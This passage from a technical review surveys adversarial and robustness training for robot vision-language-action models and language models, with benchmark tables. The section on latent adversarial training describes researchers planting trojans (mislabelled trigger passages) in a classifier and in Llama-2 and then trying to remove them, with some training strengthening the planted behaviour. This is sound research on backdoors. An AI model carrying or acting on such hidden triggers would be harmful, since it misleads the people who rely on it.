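| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
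| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

Three of these models fell from over 90% to below 20% when the camera moved. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, though the largest ones double the camera's distance or move it far around the scene. Across all ten models, the average drop was about 62 points for changes to the camera and 60 for the starting pose, compared with 30 for light and 25 for instructions.

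The smaller falls in success under reworded instructions are weak evidence of robustness, because a model that ignores its instructions is also unaffected by rewording. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success hardly changed on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks and fell sharply only on the group with long tasks. When they changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", the arm tended to fetch the soup anyway, and success fell almost to zero.

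Much of the resistance to changed light comes from the camera on the robot's wrist, whose close-up view changes less. When the main camera's picture was completely black, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded on 43% to 67% of tasks. The success rate of OpenVLA, which has no wrist camera, fell 72 points under changed light.

Combined changes were harder still. Two changes together usually lowered success by more than one would predict from multiplying their separate effects.

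More varied training data helped more with some changes than others. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 successful demonstrations, which they generated under changed conditions without an adversarial search. Success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success from new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

### Harmful changes to actions and inputs

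Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, apply adversarial training to a model's movements as well as its inputs. Their main experiments use π0, which produces movements by flow matching. During training, π0 receives a blend of a demonstrated movement A and random numbers ε,

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

and learns to predict the difference u = ε − A. In use, it starts from random numbers and removes the predicted difference in small steps until a movement remains. If o stands for the camera images and the instruction, and v for the model's prediction, the ordinary loss is

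L = ‖v(A_τ, o) − u‖²

RobustVLA adds two more losses, each with the same weight as the ordinary one.

The first concerns the movement. A search adds a small change δ to the demonstration, which also changes the blend and the target:

L_out = maximum over δ of ‖v(A_τ + τδ, o) − u + δ‖²

Guo and colleagues use three PGD steps to find the δ that gives the highest loss, with each entry limited to 0.03, or 1.5% of the allowed range. They need the loss as a substitute for actual failure because they train on recorded demonstrations and cannot run the robot after every change. They report a correlation of −0.95 between the loss and success under disturbed actions.

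The other loss concerns the inputs. A disturbance ω alters the images or the instruction, while the target stays the same:

L_in = ‖v(A_τ, ω(o)) − u‖²

Three further PGD steps add pixel noise of up to 8/255 to the altered images. The reasoning is that a dead pixel or a synonym does not change the correct movement, so it should not change the model's output either. By a rough count of passes through the network, the two searches multiply the computation for each training update by seven to nine, but they add none when the finished model runs.

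### One round of the bandit rule

There are many possible disturbances, and training on all of them at every step would be slow. Guo and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit, the standard problem of dividing one's attempts between slot machines with unknown payouts. Here the payout is harm, measured as the rise in loss that a disturbance causes. The rule chooses the disturbance with the highest score:

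score = recent harm + α√(ln n / N)

where n is the number of rounds so far, N is the number of times the rule has chosen this disturbance, and α is 1. The second term is a bonus for disturbances that have had little use, since their harm may have changed as the model learned.

Suppose that 100 rounds have passed, with these invented values for harm on a standardised scale:

| Disturbance | Times chosen | Recent harm | Bonus | Score |
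|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead pixels | 50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Image rotation | 40 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Reworded instruction | 10 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 1.28 |

The rule chooses the reworded instruction, although dead pixels do more harm, because it has tried rewording only ten times. The model then trains on reworded instructions. If their harm falls to 0.40 and their bonus to 0.65, their score becomes 1.05, and the rule chooses dead pixels next because they score 1.20.

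The equations reward a rise in loss, but the published pseudocode updates the rule with the negative of the loss. Taken literally, the pseudocode would favour the easiest disturbances, so anyone who reimplements the method should check the sign of the reward.

### Seventeen disturbances in simulation

Guo and colleagues tested the result on LIBERO with 17 disturbances. Five affect the movements: uniform noise, Gaussian noise, a constant bias, random flips and sudden spikes. Six affect the images: Gaussian noise, dead pixels, blur, colour changes, rotation and shift. Three affect the surroundings: a push on the arm, extra objects and changed lighting. The last three affect the instruction by replacing words, rearranging sentences or adding distracting text.

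They compared RobustVLA with BYOVLA, an earlier method that uses other AI models to find and paint over irrelevant parts of the picture while the robot works. They also trained a version of π0 on randomly chosen input disturbances. Average success rates for each group, in per cent, were:

| Disturbances | π0 | Random disturbances | BYOVLA | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movements (5) | 44.5 | 44.3 | 43.6 | 53.3 |
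| Images (6) | 62.6 | 69.9 | 66.6 | 90.0 |
| Surroundings (3) | 74.8 | 67.2 | 75.3 | 76.9 |
| Instructions (3) | 80.9 | 69.3 | 81.8 | 88.5 |
| All 17 | 62.6 | 61.8 | 64.0 | 76.6 |

The paper's headline gains of 12.6 points on π0 and 10.4 on OpenVLA are measured against BYOVLA. Over the unmodified models, the gains are 14.0 and 13.2 points. All these figures come from simulation. About half the gain on each model comes from two disturbances, Gaussian image noise and dead pixels. On π0, success with dead pixels rose from 20.8% to 93.8%.

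Training with random disturbances did slightly worse overall than no extra training, whereas in the traffic-sign experiments random draws often did as well as a search. The choice of disturbance seems to matter more when the candidates differ this much. Without the bandit rule, RobustVLA's average fell to 69.3%.

Movements remained the weakest point. Even the demonstrations with the worst δ contain no recoveries from a missed grasp, so the model has few examples of what to do after one.

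### What has changed since 2021

Without any disturbance, RobustVLA succeeded 95.5% of the time, compared with 96.0% for π0, so the severe loss of performance that Lechner and colleagues found in 2021 is not inevitable. Several differences could explain this: π0 starts from extensive pretraining, the ordinary loss remains part of the objective, and the changes to movements are small. Doubling the limit on these changes to 0.06 lowered undisturbed success to 93.9% without improving robustness.

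The objection about unfamiliar conditions still applies, because most of the 17 disturbances resemble those used in training. Training did not include a push on the arm, and the gain under that disturbance was only 3.7 points. The camera disturbances rotate the flat image by up to 20 degrees or shift it by up to 15%, whereas moving a real camera also changes which sides of an object are visible and which objects hide others. RobustVLA's published tests therefore do not cover the camera changes that were so damaging in LIBERO-Plus, or the changes to the starting pose.

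Guo and colleagues also tested four tasks on a real arm, a Fairino FR5, with 25 demonstrations per task. They added a neon light and extra objects, disturbed the motor calibration and the data link, and gave instructions through speech recognition. They still applied the image disturbances in software. Every method succeeded in every trial when nothing was disturbed. RobustVLA's success rate under disturbance was 65.6 percentage points higher than π0's.

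More demonstrations narrowed the gap between π0 and RobustVLA. On one task, π0's success rate rose from 37.5% with 25 demonstrations to 65.0% with 100, while RobustVLA's rose from 92.5% to 95.0%. RobustVLA's lead fell from 55 points to 30, which is still large, but a developer who compared the two using only 25 demonstrations would overestimate how much of the benefit requires adversarial training.

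### Robust to coloured light, blind to colour

A model that succeeds under a disturbance may still have stopped using information it needs. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) trained robots to tolerate changes in lighting and found that one of them could no longer reliably tell a red ball from a blue one.

In an initial attack, a search adjusted the colour, brightness, height and beam width of a simulated spotlight to disrupt SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model. Success on three groups of LIBERO tasks fell from 81.2%, 89.4% and 58.4% to zero. Random spotlights reduced success to between 8% and 22%.

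The defence was to train SmolVLA on images with random changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. The paper calls this adversarial training, but it is ordinary data augmentation, since no search selects the worst change. It seemed to remove almost all of the optimised spotlight's effect. Success under the spotlight was 78.8%, 93.2% and 47.2%, close to the same model's scores in normal light.

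Watanabe and colleagues then removed all colour from the test pictures. The original SmolVLA failed almost completely, but the augmented model's success rate hardly changed, going from 79.4% to 80.1% on one group of tasks and from 89.8% to 90.5% on another. Training had randomly varied the saturation, sometimes down to zero, so the model had already seen some grey pictures, and this result alone does not prove that it ignored colour.

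A test on a real arm gave stronger evidence. Watanabe and colleagues placed identical red and blue balls in front of the robot and told it which to pick up, in 80 trials for each condition. They also tested a remedy, ChromaGuard, which uses the same augmentation but leaves hue unchanged. Success rates in per cent were:

| Model | Training | Normal light | Spotlight attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | Standard | 78.8 | 21.3 |
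| SmolVLA | All colour changes | 48.8 | 37.5 |
| SmolVLA | ChromaGuard | 95.0 | 88.8 |
| π0.5 | Standard | 47.5 | 18.8 |
| π0.5 | All colour changes | 40.0 | 47.5 |
| π0.5 | ChromaGuard | 51.3 | 55.0 |

Trained with all colour changes, SmolVLA picked up the right ball in 39 trials in normal light and the wrong one in 37, which is close to chance. It picked the wrong ball only twice with standard training and never with ChromaGuard. This problem did not show up on a simpler task with only one ball, where both forms of augmentation reached 67.5% success under attack, compared with zero for standard training.

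The effect is much weaker on π0.5, a successor to π0. After standard training, π0.5 already confused the colours, so augmentation could not make its colour discrimination much worse, and ChromaGuard could not restore it.

The perturbation set is at fault because it includes hue shifts that make training examples wrong. Shifting every hue by 120 degrees turns a blue ball red and a red ball green. The instruction is still "pick up the red ball", but the demonstrated arm now moves to the ball that looks green instead of the one that looks red.

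ChromaGuard's set is not entirely safe either, because it still includes pictures with no saturation, in which red and blue both become grey. Random draws rarely produce such pictures, but a worst-case search might choose them repeatedly, because they would raise the loss most on a task that depends on colour. Watanabe and colleagues include a worst-case search in their objective and replace it with random draws only to save computation, but the replacement may also protect the model from these grey pictures.

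RobustVLA's colour disturbance does not change hue, so it avoids the worst of this problem. Its instruction disturbances carry a comparable risk. A model required to make the same movement when an instruction is reworded can do so by understanding both versions or by ignoring both. Testing it with a blank instruction or a different target, as Fei and colleagues did, would help show which it is doing.

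### Disturbed data first, clean data afterwards

Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *STRONG-VLA*, argue that training on clean and disturbed data together creates a conflict, because attending to fine detail helps on clean data but ignoring some of it helps on disturbed data. They therefore split training into two stages. In the first, the model learns from disturbed instructions and then from disturbed images, each of increasing severity. In the second, it trains only on clean data. The method does not search for worst-case disturbances.

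Their test has 28 disturbances, 12 of text and 16 of images, some of which they kept out of training. Average success rates on OpenVLA, in per cent, were:

| Training | Text, familiar | Text, new | Images, familiar | Images, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 47.1 | 44.9 | 47.0 | 68.6 |
| Clean and disturbed data mixed | 65.6 | 52.7 | 51.1 | 67.4 |
| First stage only | 60.3 | 51.3 | 45.0 | 64.8 |
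| Both stages | 68.1 | 55.8 | 51.3 | 68.6 |

Robustness carried over to new disturbances for text but not for images. Mixing the data came within about three points of the full method in every column, so most of the benefit came from the disturbed data rather than the two stages.

With π0, STRONG-VLA averaged 90.1% and RobustVLA 86.1% on five disturbances that both methods were tested on. STRONG-VLA did better under colour changes, with 93.3% against 69.5%, but worse under Gaussian noise, with 81.3% against 93.8%. With OpenVLA, STRONG-VLA scored only 1.0% under noise, against 60.9% for RobustVLA. The RobustVLA figures are identical to those Guo and colleagues had published, so they may not come from a new run under the same conditions.

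STRONG-VLA had mixed results in real-robot tests, with ten trials per condition. When misleading text preceded the instruction, successes at putting a carrot in a bowl rose from zero to ten. Successes at putting a cube on a plate rose from one to two with the misleading text, but fell from eight to six without any disturbance.

### Repairing the view from a new camera

Neither RobustVLA nor STRONG-VLA addresses changes in camera position. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that models fail after such changes mainly because of their spatial representations, the features the image encoder extracts about where things are. On this view, the rest of the model could still do the task if it received undistorted information about the scene.

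To test this, they froze π0.5 and adjusted only the features F that leave the image encoder:

F′ = (1 + γ) × F + β

The vectors γ and β contain 2,048 numbers each and are the same for every picture, so the correction has about 4,000 parameters. One demonstration of each task from the new viewpoint was enough to train it. It raised average success from new viewpoints in simulation from 48.5% to 87.1%. Small corrections inside the image encoder, with 4.7 million parameters, reached 90.8%, and adapting the whole model with 467 million parameters reached 90.3%.

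These results make it unlikely that the model needs to relearn its movements for each new camera. They do not fully establish where the failure arises, because a correction in one part of a network can compensate for a weakness in another. Weiqi Li and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument, but it assumes that performance falls solely because the visual features change, which is most of what they set out to show.

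Another problem with the argument is that it bounds the error by the distance between the corrected features and the average features from the original camera. Setting γ to −1 and β to that average makes the distance zero, but then every picture produces the same features and the robot gets no useful information from its camera. The experiments avoid this because they train the correction on demonstrated movements, which the robot could not reproduce without that information.

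The repair also requires demonstrations recorded after the camera has moved. OpenVLA-OFT trained on LIBERO-Plus's varied data scored 65.2% on the same viewpoints without a demonstration from any of them, so the two methods suit different situations. A factory that moves a camera once a year can easily record a new demonstration for each task, but a robot whose camera gets knocked while it works has to keep working before anyone has recorded one. Weiqi Li and colleagues report consistent success on five tasks with a real Franka arm after adaptation, but give no success rates for the unadapted model on those tasks.

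## Language models and everyday changes of wording

People give language models instructions that contain typing errors, use dialect and come in many different layouts. Developers want the answers to be equally good however the instructions are written.

Adversarial training needs a set of changes to search, which is harder to define for text than for images. A pixel's value can change slightly, from 100 to 101, but text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and no token is a small step from "dog". Trying every combination of replacements is impractical, because a 20-word sentence with ten possible substitutes for each word has 11²⁰ versions, or nearly 7 × 10²⁰. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the inner maximisation over text a hard combinatorial problem.

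Small changes to text can also change the right answer. Removing "not" from "the driver was not injured" reverses its meaning. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) point out that no known method of replacing words can guarantee that the label stays the same without human checking, because a word's meaning depends on its context.

Developers can search a list of typing errors or a set of paraphrases, which people can read and check, but they have to think of the changes in advance. They can instead perturb the numbers that represent the text inside the model. This needs no list, but nobody can read the result to check that its meaning is unchanged.

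### What ordinary variation costs

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measured how much accuracy models lose when a question changes on the surface but its answer does not. They used six multiple-choice benchmarks and four groups of changes. For each group, the table gives the loss under the most harmful change, in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks:

| Model | Typos, spacing, missing words | Extra symbols around the prompt | Added text | Paraphrase |
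|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

A typical change lowers scores less than these figures suggest. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 2%. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better with more. But when Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its average loss under three kinds of word-level change fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

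The low figures for paraphrase may be too optimistic, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and people's own rewordings can be clumsier. Romanou and colleagues note that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by standardising their language.

Changes of dialect seem to lower accuracy more. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) tested several smaller models, including GPT-4o mini and Mistral 7B, on questions rewritten in other varieties of English. Among MMLU questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, accuracy was 7 to 20 points lower in the dialect versions, with the largest drops in African American and Singaporean English. This selection somewhat exaggerates the loss, because some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, but accuracy also fell on average over all the questions.

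Rewritten questions may not resemble the way people speak or type. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) instead uses 100 extracts from recorded conversations. It tests how well models recognise grammatical features and continue the conversation, so it doesn't measure how many more questions a model would get wrong when asked in African American English.

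### Perturbing word embeddings

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that it learned in training. Gradient search works on these numbers just as it works on pixels. If E(x) stands for the embeddings of the text x, and f for the rest of the model, the objective is

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(E(x) + δ), y) ]

Zhu and colleagues limit the combined Euclidean length of the changes to all the embeddings in a text. Their method, FreeLB, makes each update as follows:

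1. Look up the embeddings and add a small random δ.
2. Run the model and compute the gradient of the loss for both δ and the model's parameters, in one backward pass.
3. Save the gradient for the parameters, and take one PGD step on δ.
4. Repeat the previous two steps K times, then update the parameters with the average of the saved gradients.

FreeLB updates the model using the δ from every step of the search, whereas ordinary PGD uses only the final one. This takes almost no more computation than PGD, but still about K times as much as standard training. FreeLB also keeps the same dropout pattern throughout the search, much like the matched dropout in pyramid training.

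Adversarial training on embeddings tends to raise accuracy on ordinary text, whereas on images it often lowers clean accuracy. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised the score of BERT-base, a small language model, from 78.3 to 79.4, and the larger RoBERTa's from 88.5 to 88.8. In *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) perturbed embeddings during the second half of BERT's pretraining, which raised its score on a reading-comprehension test from 88.5 to 90.8. Standard pretraining for about the same total time reached 89.6, so roughly half the gain came from longer training.

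### Typing errors fall outside the ball

Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, tested whether such training protects a model against typing errors. They trained DeBERTa-v3, another small language model, on 1,000 clean examples from BLESS, a task about how pairs of words are related. The search took one gradient step in an l-infinity ball. The comparison includes NEFTune, which adds random noise to the embeddings, and a hybrid that also searches all single-letter edits of one type. Accuracies are in per cent:

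| Training | Clean | Letter deleted | Letters swapped | Letter doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.8 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 68.5 |
| Embedding attack | 89.8 | 60.8 | 57.2 | 68.7 |
| Random noise | 89.1 | 61.2 | 57.2 | 69.4 |
| Hybrid with letter edits | 89.6 | 65.1 | 62.8 | 72.5 |

Training with the embedding attack barely improved robustness to typing errors. Cohen and colleagues explain that an error often splits a word into different tokens. "Card" is a single token, but "crd" becomes "c" and "rd", whose embeddings are far from the original. Zhu and colleagues call their embedding adversary strictly stronger than one that edits text, but this cannot be true for edits that move the embeddings outside the allowed ball or change the number of tokens. The hybrid did better, though it was trained on all three kinds of error in the test.

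On a small sample of bank customers' questions, training with embedding attacks raised accuracy by 17 to 19 points when the test questions had words replaced, deleted or swapped. Accuracy on unaltered questions rose more, by 23.6 points, so the model improved in general but the gap between unaltered and altered questions widened. These gains came with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the whole model. Training the whole model this way raised accuracy by 1.3 points on unaltered questions and by less than one point on altered ones.

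A developer whose main concern is typing errors can add some to the training data. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) reports that instruction tuning on partly misspelled inputs improved accuracy on inputs with such errors and kept accuracy on clean inputs within a point of the baseline. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, also found that changing the text in training improved robustness more than changing the embeddings, which did more for accuracy on ordinary data.

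### Latent adversarial training

Later layers of a model represent more abstract properties of a text than its spelling. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, perturb these internal activations, in the hope of triggering failures for which nobody has found an input. Split the model into early layers f and later layers g. The objective becomes

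minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

For each batch, the early layers process the text, and PGD searches for the δ that most increases the loss computed from the later layers' output. The method also keeps every perturbed activation between the lowest and highest values in the unperturbed batch, to avoid activations unlike any the model normally produces. Training then updates the parameters using the perturbed activations and the correct answer. RLAT is similar but perturbs several layers of an image classifier at once.

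The search may find activations that no real text can produce. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it may reach failures that a search over known inputs would miss. The drawback is that ε has no clear meaning. A limit of eight brightness steps is easy to picture, but nobody can say how much rewording corresponds to a given distance in the third layer.

In their main text classification experiment, Casper and colleagues used DeBERTa-v3-large, which has 24 layers, and perturbed the third. The model classified whether a passage describes someone being injured. They first planted eight trojans, which were specific passages with wrong labels, each repeated 250 times in the data, to create failures that later training would not reveal. They then trained the model further on clean data, using either latent attacks, embedding attacks, or random changes to the activations. They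 tested it on ordinary passages, the eight trojans, and passages that people had written to fool such classifiers.

Casper and colleagues used each method to train many versions of the model, with different radii and training times. They plotted clean performance against robustness and compared the area under the curve formed by the best combinations. Latent attacks improved this area by 1.1% more than embedding attacks for the human-written passages, and by 1.0% more for the trojans. The advantage was clearest among models that balanced the two goals, but at the extremes the other methods sometimes did better. The gain is small compared with their image experiment, where the corresponding figure for unfamiliar attacks was 68%.

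Results were mixed for Llama-2-7B-chat, a model that generates text. On one dataset, latent attacks in its fourth layer gave a better trade-off between keeping desirable text and forgetting undesirable text than embedding attacks did. On another, the trade-off was about the same. For removing trojans, each method did better on one dataset, although the trojans were identical. Under some settings, all three kinds of training strengthened the planted behaviour.

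Accuracy depends heavily on which layer is perturbed. When Cohen and colleagues perturbed internal layers of BERT, accuracy was about 6%, compared with 58% when they perturbed the embeddings. Their settings may have suited embeddings but not deeper layers, since Casper and colleagues got their best results by searching for a good layer and trying several radii.

### From planted failures to paraphrases

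Trojans and passages written to fool a classifier are unfamiliar to the model, but they are not everyday changes of wording. Later work has mostly continued to focus on deliberate misuse. For example, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) studies how models refuse harmful requests.

Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, provide a more direct test. They fine-tuned two language models on ordinary instructions and tested them on 100 requests, each with ten paraphrases that people had checked. They also proposed a variant, latent adversarial paraphrasing (LAP), which reverses the usual search. Instead of the most harmful change within a small distance, it looks for the largest change that barely affects the loss:

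maximise ‖δ‖, subject to |loss with δ − loss without δ| ≤ ε

The reasoning is that a paraphrase may move the activations a long way without changing the meaning. In an earlier model, the paraphrases that got the worst answers tended to be further from the original request, though the correlation was only 0.36.

The score is the win rate, the probability that a judge model prefers the answer to one by GPT-4. "Worst" uses only the lowest-scoring wording of each request. Results in per cent were:

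| Training | Llama 3 8B, original | Llama 3 8B, average | Llama 3 8B, worst | Mistral 7B, original | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.1 | 15.4 | 1.4 | 7.9 | 12.6 | 0.0 |
| Added paraphrases | 11.5 | 13.8 | 1.8 | 9.7 | 12.4 | 1.6 |
| Consistent answers | 10.8 | 11.6 | 3.1 | 8.7 | 10.5 | 1.0 |
| Latent attacks | 11.0 | 15.0 | 2.0 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 1.4 |
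| LAP | 12.6 | 15.5 | 2.0 | 11.1 | 14.1 | 1.6 |

Every method raised the worst-case win rate, but by less than two percentage points. Another table in the same paper lists a worst-case rate of 5.0% for LAP on Llama 3 8B, three points above the figure here. If settings or chance can change the result that much, the ranking of the methods means little. Plain latent attacks slightly lowered the average win rate on both models. On Llama 3 8B, they also cut accuracy on an easy science test from 80.3% to 62.8%, a drop that LAP avoided.

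Latent adversarial training helps against planted failures, but it has not clearly helped against natural rewording. Adding 10,000 paraphrases to the training data did about as well in the worst case as either latent method, and a developer can check the paraphrases by reading them.

### Training for the same answer

Consistency training is another option. It penalises a model for responding differently to two versions of a request. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) writes the objective in a general form:

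minimise over θ: average of d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) )

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are two versions, such as two wordings, f is the model's output or internal activations, and d measures the difference. AugMix's consistency loss has this form for images. The method needs no correct answers, so data is easier to collect, but a model that gives the same wrong answer both times gets a perfect score. Developers therefore usually combine the consistency loss with the ordinary loss.

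Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared this approach with simply training on varied prompts. They trained four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, then tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of task, using several prompt templates for each. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure how much the model's answer overlaps with the expected one.

The simplest method, which trains on many templates but uses only one in each batch, was the most reliable. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama, it raised the score with the worst template from 0.21 to 0.36. Putting all the templates for an example in one batch worked less well, apparently because they pulled 57% to 64% of the parameters in conflicting directions. The consistency loss made answers more alike on the training tasks for the two Llama models, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks.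 After every kind of training, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40% to 57% of performance.

Sadrieh and Štefánik did not include adversarial training. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports a small comparison on a logic task in which FreeLB and a consistency loss both scored 57.53. The developers kept the consistency loss because it took less computing time.

### Few tests on large models

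The largest model in these training experiments has 13 billion parameters. Fu and Barez tested it on only 40 requests, where LAP's worst-case win rate was 4.0%, compared with 2.5% for both added paraphrases and plain latent attacks. *Brittlebench* measures how much stronger models respond to changed prompts, but does not retrain them. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether embedding or latent attacks make a frontier model more reliable under typing errors, dialect or unfamiliar prompt formats.

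More capable models may need different training data as well as a better search. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, observe that adversarially trained language models still fail when someone rewords a request in simple ways. They attribute this to training sets that cover too little of what people might write, so they generate more varied requests with a second language model and apply adversarial training to those. They report much better resistance to attacks, but this result doesn't show whether the same variety would help with ordinary typing errors.

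## Adapting large pretrained models at lower cost

Many developers now fine-tune a pretrained model instead of training one from scratch, and adversarial training makes fine-tuning much slower. Each step of the search for an adversarial perturbation adds a forward and backward pass to the one that standard training needs, so a K-step search makes training take roughly K + 1 times as long. If standard fine-tuning takes an hour, it takes about two hours with a one-step search and about eleven with a ten-step search.

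A longer search needs hardly any more memory, because the passes run one after another and each can reuse the previous one's memory. Training has to store the model's weights, their gradients, the running averages that the optimiser keeps for each weight, and the activations needed for the backward pass. With the common optimiser Adam and four-byte numbers, the first three take 16 bytes per weight, or about 88 GiB for a model with 5.9 billion weights. A method can therefore save a lot of time without saving memory, or the reverse.

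### Fewer passes

Early work tried to reduce training time. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) computed gradients for both the weights and the pixels in one backward pass. Their method updates the weights and the perturbation together, m times on each batch, and divides the number of epochs by m. With m = 8, training on CIFAR-10 took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for standard training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD. The network was 86.0% accurate on clean images and 46.8% accurate under a 20-step attack, close to the 87.3% and 45.8% of Mądry and colleagues' network.

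Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, went back to a single gradient step, which researchers had dismissed as too weak, and started it from a random point in the ball. They measured how long each method took to reach 45% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, using the same network and processor:

| Method | Passes per update | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
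| Free, m = 8 | 1 | 13.1 | 80 | 17.4 |
| Single step | 2 | 25.4 | 15 | 6.3 |
| Seven-step PGD | 8 | 104.9 | 10 | 17.5 |

The seconds per epoch match the K + 1 count almost exactly. Free training has the shortest epochs but needs so many that it saves no time over PGD here. Cutting seven steps to one made training less than three times as fast. The original PGD code took 83 hours on the same hardware, so most of the speed-up came from a smaller network, a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic.

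RLAT and the shared-pattern version of pyramid training, both described earlier, also take about twice as long as standard training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step adversarial training can fail suddenly, often within a single epoch. When Wong and colleagues started the step from the unaltered image, the network finished with 85.2% clean accuracy and 0.0% under a 50-step attack. A random start raised accuracy under that attack to 44.0%, but it fell back to zero when they doubled the step size to 16/255. They called this failure catastrophic overfitting, and it resembles what Mądry and colleagues had seen with one-step attacks. The failure doesn't show in clean accuracy, and accuracy under the single-step attack even rises. Wong and colleagues detected it by running PGD on a small batch of training images and stopped training when accuracy under PGD collapsed.

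Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, examined a network that had failed in this way after training at 8/255. It did well against single-step attacks of size 6/255 but badly against weaker ones of size 2/255. This resembles the σ-overfitting that Kireev and colleagues found with Gaussian noise, where a network fitted one noise level and did worse at lower ones. Teymourian and colleagues recommend varying the step length during training. They also propose using the cosine similarity between the gradient used for the attack and the gradient at the attacked picture as a warning signal. Training already computes nearly all of this, and in their example the similarity began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies visibly diverged.

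The reason a random start helps is less clear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, concluded that it helps by making the perturbation shorter on average, and that the variety of the perturbations is not crucial. The single step relies on a linear approximation of the loss, which is more accurate over a short distance. They also found that a random start does not prevent the failure at larger radii. A developer who trains against corruptions at around 1/255 is therefore at less risk of this failure than one who trains against attackers at 8/255.

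### Updating a few per cent of the weights

Sparse adversarial fine-tuning (SAFT), the method in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, saves memory instead. It starts from the observation that a few weights receive most of the gradient during adversarial training. In a ViT-B, the top 5% received 67.7% of the total. SAFT works as follows:

1. Run one epoch of adversarial training and record, for each weight θᵢ, the average size of its gradient on attacked pictures, sᵢ = average of |∂L(θ, x + δ, y)/∂θᵢ|.
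2. Select the weights with the highest scores among the main matrices of the transformer. The target is the top 5%, though the reported count for ViT-B, 3.1 million, is 3.6% of the model.
3. Train adversarially for 40 epochs, updating only the selected weights and leaving the rest at their pretrained values.

Accuracy depends heavily on which weights are trained. Training a random 5% gave 52.3% clean accuracy and 11.9% under a 20-step PGD attack. Training the 5% with the largest gradients on clean images gave 54.3% and 25.4%, while SAFT's selection gave 82.6% and 44.4%. The selection doesn't have to be perfect, since by the tenth epoch only 56% of the selected weights would still have been chosen.

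SAFT stores gradients and optimiser averages only for the selected weights. On ViT-B, this lowered peak memory from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB. The saving is modest because activations take up most of the memory in a model of this size. For the model with 5.9 billion weights, the 88 GiB would fall to 46 by the paper's calculation, but the largest network in its experiments has 86 million weights.

SAFT saves no time, because the search for adversarial examples still needs every pass through the whole network. Forty epochs took 4.84 hours, excluding the selection epoch, compared with 4.86 for full adversarial training. LoRA took longer, at 7.08 hours, probably because every pass also goes through its added matrices.

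### SAFT under corruption and natural shift

The natural-shift tests were CIFAR-10.1, a second test set that other researchers collected by the original procedure, and the part of CINIC-10 that takes pictures of the same ten classes from ImageNet. Accuracies for ViT-B in per cent were:

| Training | Clean | PGD attack | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10.1 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 96.3 | 0.0 | 86.8 | – | – |
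| Full | 85.0 | 43.6 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 60.1 |
| LoRA | 79.5 | 41.6 | 70.7 | 66.5 | 56.5 |
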